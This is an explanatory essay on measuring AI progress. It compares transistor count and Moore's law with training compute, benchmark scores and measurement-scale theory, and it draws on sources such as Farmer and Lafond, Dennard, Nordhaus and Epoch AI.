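# Why AI progress has no single natural metric

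## What it takes to measure the progress of a technology

Researchers, companies and governments judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving by following quantities such as the computation used to develop a system, its test scores, the length of the tasks it can complete and the revenue it earns. For computer chips, decades of forecasts known as Moore's law relied on a single quantity, the number of transistors on a chip. Whether AI has a comparable quantity depends partly on AI itself and partly on how people measure technologies in general.

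### Technology laws

A technology law is a steady historical trend in some quantity that describes a technology, either over time or over the total amount produced so far. Forecasters extend the trend into the future. Moore's law is the best-known law of change over time. Wright's law, from 1936, relates the cost of a product to its cumulative production.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such regularities predict. They took cost histories for 53 technologies and wrote a generalised Moore's law as

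p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

where p_t is the cost of one unit at time t, p_0 is the starting cost and μ is the rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Real costs wander around such a curve. Farmer and Lafond therefore treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by μ plus a random shock, and because the shocks add up, forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. The two researchers then put themselves at dates in the past, forecast from the data up to that point, and compared the forecasts with what happened. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies followed one common distribution, which allowed them to attach probabilities to new forecasts. From prices up to 2013, for example, they put the chance that solar modules would cost as much or more in 2030 at roughly 5%.

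Some technologies do not get cheaper over time. In the same data, the price of coal fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, while the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

It seems to matter little whether a forecaster plots progress against time or cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law, which uses time, and Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law only slightly ahead. But a forecaster needs a quantity to plot on the vertical axis, because without one there is no trend to forecast.

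Someone has to choose which quantity to measure. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had data for it and could use it to compare technologies. Even so, their chart of energy prices gave coal and nuclear power in dollars per kilowatt-hour and solar modules in dollars per watt of capacity, and they described the alignment of the two axes as purely suggestive. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) used a collection of 71 metrics for 28 technological domains. Most of these metrics divided performance by dollars or by some other constraint, such as volume, and in those domains the yearly rates of improvement were similar whichever constraint the metric used.

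Progress can also be uneven even when its long-run rate is steady. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined about 1.74 million product records for electronic components and followed 29 technical capabilities in detail. In three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, the initial gain made up 79.3% of the total improvement on average, measured in logarithms. A long-run growth rate fitted to such a record would give the correct average but would not reliably predict the improvement in any particular year.

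### Models, training and benchmarks

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by passing it through a large network of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

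The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs. Using the model after training is called inference. Some recent models, known as reasoning systems, use much more computation during inference because they generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Developers also add software that gives models tools such as a web browser or a memory. A test result therefore depends on the model, the software around it and how much computation the tester allows.

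A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. A simple one might consist of 500 chemistry questions and an answer key, with the share of correct answers as the score. Nobody can test a model on every input it might receive, so a benchmark uses performance on a limited set of examples as a proxy for performance in the real world, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

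### Inputs, performance and effects

The measures people propose for AI progress describe different things: inputs, performance and effects. Inputs are the computation, data and skilled labour that developers use, and the money that pays for them. Performance is how well a system does on tests. Effects are the changes that result when people use the system, such as changes in the time a task takes, a company's revenue or the number of jobs in an occupation.

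A school has all of these too: a budget, exam results, and how well its pupils do later in life. A larger budget may well lead to better results, and better results to better jobs, but the budget doesn't measure how much the pupils learned. Some useful quantities combine categories, such as the price per watt of solar capacity, which divides money by performance.

Anyone who measured AI progress by only one input, the size of models, would have missed much of the recent improvement in performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models with more data and computation in initial training.

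Performance and effects can also diverge. The same assessment describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen this in its own work. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recounts, METR's tests showed rapid improvement in the programming tasks that models could complete. Yet in a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they estimated that they had been about 20% faster. In early 2026, METR estimated that the tools were by then probably speeding developers up by about 20%. The trial measured how AI tools changed the speed of particular people doing particular work, not which tasks models could complete, so it does not show that the test results were wrong.

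Researchers who study older technologies similarly distinguish a product's technical features from the services it provides. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that the value of higher bandwidth or larger memory depends on the component's other attributes and on the application. The same increase can therefore determine which component one buyer chooses but have no value to another buyer.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

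After choosing what to measure, people still have to work out what the numbers mean. The psychologist Stevens (1946) set out the standard classification of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, written after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured. He sorted scales by how one can change their numbers without losing information.

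An ordinal scale gives only order. Race placings, for example, show that the first runner beat the second, but not whether the margin was a tenth of a second or a minute. Replacing the placings 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 50 would lose no information. Such a change is called an order-preserving transformation because it keeps the ranking, though it changes the sizes of the gaps.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104 and the rises are 18 and 36. The zero, however, is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

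A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it measures temperature from absolute zero. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10% higher. Multiplying by a constant, as when converting inches to centimetres, is the only change that preserves a ratio scale.

The type of scale determines what we can conclude from a record of progress. Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and they score 1, 2 and 4 on some test. The table gives these scores and two order-preserving transformations of them.

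| Model | Score | Logarithm of the score (base 2) | 1 minus 1/score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |

The yearly gain grows from 1 to 2 in the raw scores, so progress appears to accelerate. The gain is 1 each year in the logarithms, so progress appears steady. It shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 in the last column, so progress appears to slow. The models rank in the same order in all three columns. If the test gives only an ordinal scale, the data provide no reason to prefer one column over another.

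The ambiguity disappears when the unit has a fixed meaning. If the scores were tonnes that three cranes could lift, the load would rise by growing amounts and also double each year. Both statements would be true without conflicting, because a tonne is the same amount everywhere on the scale. The choice of column matters in practice for AI, where one well-known index of benchmark results rises in roughly a straight line, while estimates of the length of task that models can complete grow exponentially.

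Different claims about progress need different kinds of scale. "This model is better than the last one" needs only order. "Progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of two gains, so it needs equal intervals. "Twice as capable" and "capability doubles every year" also need a true zero. Averages need equal intervals too. Stevens observed that an order-preserving transformation never changes which case is the median but can change which case is at the mean.

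Stevens advised caution about conclusions drawn from averages on ordinal scales, but he did not want to forbid such averages, since psychologists often got fruitful results from them. Several physicists, including Norman Campbell, were stricter and denied that putting things in order was enough to count as measurement at all. The dispute was partly about the word "measurement", and an ordinal scale supports the same claims either way.

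### From a score to what people care about

A count of correct answers is a ratio scale, because zero means none and forty is twice as many as twenty. But few people care about the answers for their own sake. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of users who want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since this determines whether they can rely on the system to file taxes or price insurance. A score of zero on a hard mathematics test does not mean zero mathematical ability, and a doubled score need not mean doubled ability.

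Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea for cases in which a tester reads a score as the measure of a quality that no agreed procedure defines, such as proneness to anxiety.

One step is to infer from a score how good a model is at the thing tested. A model may score high on a set of algebra problems because it is good at algebra, or because its developer trained it on those problems. The set may also cover only a small part of algebra. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the first fault construct irrelevance, where something irrelevant to the subject influences the score, and the second construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of its subject. Irrelevant influences are particularly hard to detect because they can raise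 or lower a score.

The other step is from what the test measures to what people care about. A model may be good at algebra and still be of little help to an accountant whose problem is missing receipts. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but who may use a block test because the score predicts something that does matter. Even if the test measures skill with blocks well, that prediction needs separate evidence.

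These steps preserve the order of measurements more easily than their relative sizes. Typing speed in words per minute has a true zero and equal units, and an employer might reasonably expect the faster of two typists to be the better secretary, other things being equal. But someone who types 80 words a minute isn't necessarily twice as good a secretary as someone who types 40. That would require a secretary's value to be proportional to typing speed, which is a much stronger assumption than that speed helps.

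Temperature once presented the same difficulty, but thermometers came to track it very closely. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first felt that some objects were hotter than others, then found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in line with that feeling. Observers agreed better about the mercury than about the feeling, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time kinetic theory explained why the mercury expanded, the thermometer had become more trustworthy than the sense of touch first used to check it. AI benchmarks have not reached that point. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they differ from rulers because they measure abstract constructs indirectly, and those constructs have no definite metric.

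Transistor count supported a technology law for chips, on a scale whose steps had a fixed meaning, and it stayed close to what people wanted to know. The question is whether any of the candidate quantities can do the same for AI and, if none can, how much anyone can still say about the pace of AI progress.

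## Why transistor count worked for chips

### What Moore counted

A transistor is a small electrical switch. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and other components wired together. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the American company Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast of how many components a chip would hold ten years later.

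Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, rather than on the largest chip anyone could make. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or twenty, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But every extra component is another place for a defect, so a smaller share of chips work, and beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

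According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through only five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The number of transistors on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and 16 yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give about 65,000 in 1975.

Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, returned to the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The yearly doubling had continued, but his chart now showed a slightly different quantity, the component count of "complex integrated circuits" by year of introduction, whether or not those chips had the lowest cost per component.

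Moore also split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100, needed to reach 65,000, to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

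According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, the Caltech professor Carver Mead had by then begun to call the trend a law. Others then stated it differently. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), described it as a trend in transistors per square inch and gave Moore's revised forecast as a doubling every 18 months. Allan, in *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, described a doubling of components per chip every 24 months. In Intel's *Press Kit*, the executive Ann Kelleher listed advances in packaging and architecture among the ways to maintain Moore's law.

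Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives an increase of about 1,000 times, doubling every 18 months about 100 times, and doubling every 24 months 32 times. Components per chip and components per square inch aren't interchangeable either, because the largest chips had grown 20-fold in area by 1975.

### Dennard scaling

Few buyers wanted transistors for their own sake. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* points out that the doubling of transistors does not directly matter in people's lives, but the capacity of computers does. A paper in *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) similarly argues that Moore's law is meaningfully linked to the price of electronic functions only under additional assumptions.

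Much of the link came from physics. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit of area. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out the rules for shrinking the MOSFET, the type of transistor that came to dominate computing. In a MOSFET, a voltage on a part called the gate controls whether current flows through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the two.

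Dennard and colleagues started with a working transistor and a number κ (kappa), the factor by which they wanted to shrink it. They divided every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer. They divided the voltages by κ as well, and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and it still works as a switch. The rest follows by arithmetic:

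- Length and width both fall to 1/κ, so the area falls to 1/κ² and κ² times as many transistors fit on the same silicon.
- The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to VC/I, where V is voltage, C is capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and I is current. All three fall to 1/κ, so the delay also falls to 1/κ, and the circuit can run κ times as fast.
- The power a circuit uses is VI, which falls to 1/κ².
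- A given area now holds κ² times as many circuits, each using 1/κ² of the power, so the heat from that area does not change.

Rieger (2019), in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, works through the case of κ = 1.4, which shrinks every length to about 0.7 of its original value. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same area of silicon. Each circuit runs 40% faster on half the power, and it costs half as much if the price of silicon per unit area stays the same. Performance per watt per dollar therefore rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2 × 2 = 5.6.

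This is why one count could stand in for several things that buyers wanted. If manufacturers followed the rules, anyone who knew that transistor density had doubled could estimate the changes in speed, energy use and cost. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes that differed by a factor of κ = 5. The measured curves of the large and small transistors were quite similar once the voltage and current scales for the small ones were divided by five.

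They also found exceptions. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and how sharply it turns off depends on temperature, which engineers cannot reduce by a factor of κ in a device meant for ordinary rooms. Wires were another exception, because a thinner wire has more resistance, so signals crossing a shrunken chip do not speed up along with the transistors. This problem was relatively minor for the chips of 1974.

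### How the trend became a target

Moore and Dennard gave the chip industry a basis for planning. Bohr (2007) writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that Dennard's rules became a roadmap for predictable improvements in density, speed and power. New generations of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years during the 1970s and 1980s.

Intel could not keep to such a schedule alone, because it bought materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies, which had to be ready at the same time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. He and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry for this reason and created formal roadmaps that set the direction and pace of work.

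The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, started a national roadmap committee in 1992. The committee became international in 1997, when organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and it published its first roadmap in 1998. Its aim, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, was to agree internationally on the technologies that the industry should develop up to 15 years ahead.

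Moore's law was accurate partly because companies spent money to make it come true, and each had reason to keep pace because it expected the others to. This doesn't make the trend less useful to an outside forecaster, as long as companies keep aiming for it and can reach it. But a curve fitted to another technology may be less steady if nobody has organised suppliers around a shared target.

### Six conditions for a workable variable

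The history of chips suggests six conditions that a quantity should meet to be the basis of a technology law. A quantity that meets all six is a workable variable.

1. Anyone can count it and get the same number. A transistor is a physical object, and two engineers who examine the same chip design should agree on how many it contains, even if they work for rival companies.

2. It has a true zero and equal steps. Transistor count forms a ratio scale, so "doubles every two years" has a literal meaning.

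3. Its definition stays fixed for decades. A transistor on Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, counts as one, and so does a transistor on a recent phone chip. The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, wrote in 2020 that transistors had shrunk by a factor of roughly 1,000 in length since 1971, while the number on a single chip had risen about 15-million-fold. That is about 24 doublings in 49 years, or one every two years.

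4. It has no ceiling in the range of interest. A percentage stops at 100, but a count can keep rising. In 1965 Gordon Moore checked that there was room for his forecast: 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were already an inch or more across.

5. Makers can plan and aim for it. Engineers could break a target for the number of components into targets for chip area, line width and circuit design, as Gordon Moore did in 1975, and give each to the people who worked on it.

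6. It moves closely with what users value. Under Dennard's rules, more transistors on the same area came with faster circuits, lower energy use and lower cost, in known proportions.

### After Dennard scaling broke down

Transistor count has tracked value closely for less of its history than its reputation suggests. Dennard and colleagues published their scaling rules in 1974, but chips still commonly ran at 5 volts until about 1990. Rieger finds that manufacturers followed the voltage rule most closely from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, and even then heat per square centimetre rose. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues also acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry had not followed the rules completely.

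Then leakage stopped the voltage from falling. The current that a transistor leaks when it is off grows exponentially as its switching voltage is lowered. With voltages nearly constant, the power used by each transistor no longer fell fast enough to offset the greater number packed into the same area. Processors reached about 100 watts per square centimetre in the mid-2000s, and beyond that level it is very hard to remove the heat fast enough.

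The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip that keeps gaining transistors will eventually melt. Yet the count kept doubling about every two years. To avoid the heat, designers gave up further increases in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, and put several processors, or cores, on one chip. They also left parts of the chip slowed down or switched off some of the time. The transistors in the switched-off parts, known as dark silicon, still add to the count even though they are doing no work.

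Software that could divide its work among several cores still benefited, but programs that had to run one step at a time gained less. In the late 1990s, such programs became 2.3 times as fast every two years on a standard test. After clock speeds stalled, better processor design multiplied the work done in each clock cycle by only about 1.4 every two years.

Rieger combined speed, power and cost into one estimate of how much value a circuit gained every two years. The table shows this estimate next to the number of transistors per chip.

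| Period | Transistors per chip, over two years | Performance per watt, per dollar, over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the early 1990s | about 2 times | about 2.9 times |
| 1995–2000 | about 2 times | 7.2 to 10.3 times |
| 2010–2017 | about 2 times | 2.4 to 4.7 times |

The figures in the last column are rough and cover general-purpose processors. Rieger notes that specialised processors, such as graphics processors, probably improved much more in the later period on the tasks that suit them. Still, the transistor count alone would not have shown the acceleration of the 1990s or the slowdown afterwards. Rieger suggests that the decade of Dennard scaling may have been the exception and that later progress was a return to normal.

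Another popular measure lost its meaning. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a length in nanometres. Through the 1970s and 1980s that length matched features of the chip, including the length of the transistor's gate, but the match began to fail in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the "130-nanometre" node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's "22-nanometre" transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates. Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap, told Samuel K. Moore that the number by then had "absolutely no meaning".

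Transistor count avoided this problem, but it becomes less definite when people convert it into a density. Memory cells pack together more tightly than the circuits that do calculations, so the density depends on which part of the chip one measures. Samuel K. Moore gives 286 million transistors per square millimetre for the densest memory array then reported. In *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, he reports that a group of university and industry researchers put leading-edge logic at 38 million. The group was proposing a replacement for node names, partly because names shrinking towards zero made the field look finished to students. It wanted a number that would rise without a natural endpoint, but ended up with three: the densities of logic, of memory and of the connections between them.

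### Measuring the service instead of the part

Nordhaus measured what computers did instead of counting their transistors. He defined computer power as how many times a machine could perform a standard set of computations in a given time, then calculated what each computation cost. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. This let him compare clerks, mechanical calculators and modern computers, using data on more than 200 devices.

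By this measure, computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. The rapid growth began in the mid-1940s, well before the first integrated circuit, so a chart of components per chip would miss the start of it. Between 1982 and 2001, performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied.

Measuring the service is also difficult, because the service changes. Early machines could only add, and nobody would judge a modern computer by addition alone. Nordhaus therefore linked a series of tests, from addition times to suites of modern software, into one index. To check the result, he had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The index gave 410 billion, which is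 close for a comparison over such a range.

Over short periods the choice of tests mattered more. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests on the same 30 computers, sold over 11 months. The two sets produced closely matching rankings of the machines, but performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one and 27% on the other. The margins of error were wide, and he could not explain the difference. He also observed that none of the tests weighted tasks by their economic importance. One widely used suite included calculations from quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics that few households use.

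Later work suggests that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after growth in clock speeds slowed. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the fall in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s. When progress in computing slowed therefore depends on whether one measures the speed of a single processor or the price of computation.

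Lighting is an easier case, because light has changed much less than computing. Nordhaus chose it for that reason in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He estimated the price of light regardless of its source, and found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in that price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

The amount of visible light is usually measured in lumen-hours. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that a million lumen-hours in the United Kingdom cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. Much of the gain came from switching technologies. Candles improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy between 1700 and 1900, but gas lamps reached 880 by 1950 and electric lights reached the thousands. The price of a lumen-hour covers all of these gains, most of which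 a law about candles would have missed, but it leaves out smoke, smell and the risk of fire.

Solar power has a similar variable, the price of a watt of capacity, which Farmer and Lafond used in their forecasts. A module's capacity is its output under standard test conditions, so a watt is comparable across manufacturers and decades. But buyers want electricity, and the amount they get from each watt depends on how sunny the site is. They also pay for installation and sometimes storage.

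Prices like these reflect what users want more closely than a count of parts does, and they remain usable when one technology replaces another. Makers also have less control over prices than over part counts, because prices depend on fuel, wages and competition too. Economists who track the price of a fixed level of AI performance must decide which tasks to hold fixed, a problem Nordhaus also had with computers.

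### How well transistor count met the conditions

Transistor count has a true zero and equal steps. It has also not reached a ceiling, although there is a limit to how small a transistor can be. Gargini expected chip-printing methods to reach their limit around 2029, after which manufacturers would have to stack transistors in layers to fit more into the same area.

People could agree on how many transistors a whole chip had, but not always on its transistor density. Although the transistor remained a fixed unit for more than half a century, people repeatedly reworded Moore's law, which gives some support to the argument that transistor count was not a natural metric either. Chipmakers planned around the count for decades. By 2020, though, only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were still pursuing the most advanced logic chips.

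Transistor count closely tracked what users valued only for a time, most clearly from the early 1990s to the early 2000s. The two were never proportional, and doubling the count did not double performance per watt, per dollar, in any of Rieger's three periods.

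## Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It resembles transistor count more closely than any other proposed measure of AI progress does, because both are plain counts of something physical.

### How to count the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Training takes so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).

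When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it in two ways. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains both.

One method starts from the model and its data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer of the network the computer has to work out how the error depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That makes six FLOP per weight per token:

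C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training sets, nearly all of them weights) and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026) gives a round example: 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens come to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula is a shortcut for counting operations layer by layer. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind most later language models, had 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while the layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that are used only to look up a list of numbers for each token, which requires no arithmetic. Without them, the formula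 gives 6.8 × 10^18.

The other method starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation rate. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI calculates

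2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

With 50% utilisation, the same report from OpenAI would imply 1.35 × 10^22.

### Growth since 2010

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* applied both methods to a series of milestone systems. The main record today is Epoch AI's dataset, which began with a report on compute trends across three eras of machine learning and now covers more than 3,500 models dating back to 1950.

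Across the models in this record, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because developers spent more money. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports growth by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

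Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, contributing about a third of the total increase in training compute since 2018. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Compute growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the largest publicly estimated training run as of autumn 2026, at nearly 10^27 FLOP. Info Data takes this figure from a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates, and notes that it is more than 50 million times the compute of GPT-1 in 2018. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on when somebody would reach 10^27 FLOP, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. So the record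 only doubled in about a year, whereas the trend implied a fivefold rise. This might be a slowdown, but two estimates are weak evidence for one. Even the figures that Epoch AI labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those labeled "Speculative" by a factor of about 30.

### Where the count becomes ambiguous

Training compute easily meets several of the six conditions. It has a true zero, equal steps and no ceiling, though money, electricity and chip supply limit how fast it can grow. Developers can plan for it because they can convert a target in FLOP directly into a number of chips and weeks of training.

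The definition of training compute has stayed fairly stable since the 1950s, but it depends on some conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some software tools count as one operation and Epoch counts as two. Some older models used whole numbers instead of decimals, and for these Epoch counts whole-number operations.

Number formats also make training compute harder to interpret. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, but its calculations are less precise. In Epoch AI's averages for hardware in use in 2021, chips performed 366 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 65 trillion on 32-bit numbers. A developer who switched to the shorter format could therefore run more than five times as many operations on the same chips in the same time. Because Epoch counts both kinds of operation equally, training compute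 would rise accordingly, whether or not the model improved in proportion.

Sparse models make it less clear what the count represents. A mixture-of-experts model is split into parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch counts only the active experts. Suppose a sparse model has 800 billion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and is trained on a trillion tokens. Its training compute would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as that of the ordinary model in Info Data's example, even though it has eight times as many parameters to store what it learns.

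### Equal compute, unequal models

Training compute most clearly fails the last condition, that the quantity should move closely with what users value. It measures how much computation was used to train a model, and a model trained with less can be more useful. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

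A comparison of many models gives a better idea of how typical this is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

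where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which lets a curve flatten out as scores approach 0% or 100%. The period and developer terms capture advantages shared by all models of the same date or the same company, and the remainder is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. They estimated b at 0.79. For a model that scores 50%, ten times the compute would thus predict a score of about 69%.

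Compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for compute, developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a test of difficult mathematics, it would have needed 186 times as much. No single rate therefore converts FLOP into performance, because the rate depends on the model and the test.

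Compute appears to matter much more among the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of performance to compute for the best-scoring model in the earliest of their three periods, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest period. This is good evidence that developers needed a great deal of compute to reach the highest scores of the time. But the data end in March 2025, before GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less compute.

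The compute needed to reach a given level of performance changes over time. Models built with methods from the earliest period studied would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the MMLU-Pro performance of models from the latest. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that could pass a low threshold on the test fell 50-fold. Researchers try to correct for such gains by converting training compute into effective compute, which requires estimating how much algorithms have improved.

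### Computation outside the headline number

GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to make much better use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let developers match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch cautions that the saving varies by benchmark and that it had little data for the estimate.

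The compute total for a final training run also leaves out the research and development that came before it. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

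Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small model trained on text written by a larger "teacher" model benefits from the computation used to train that teacher. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the teacher's training. If it does, a developer that used one teacher for ten small models would have to count the same operations ten times or divide them among the models. If it doesn't, the small model's total is lower than it could have been without the teacher.

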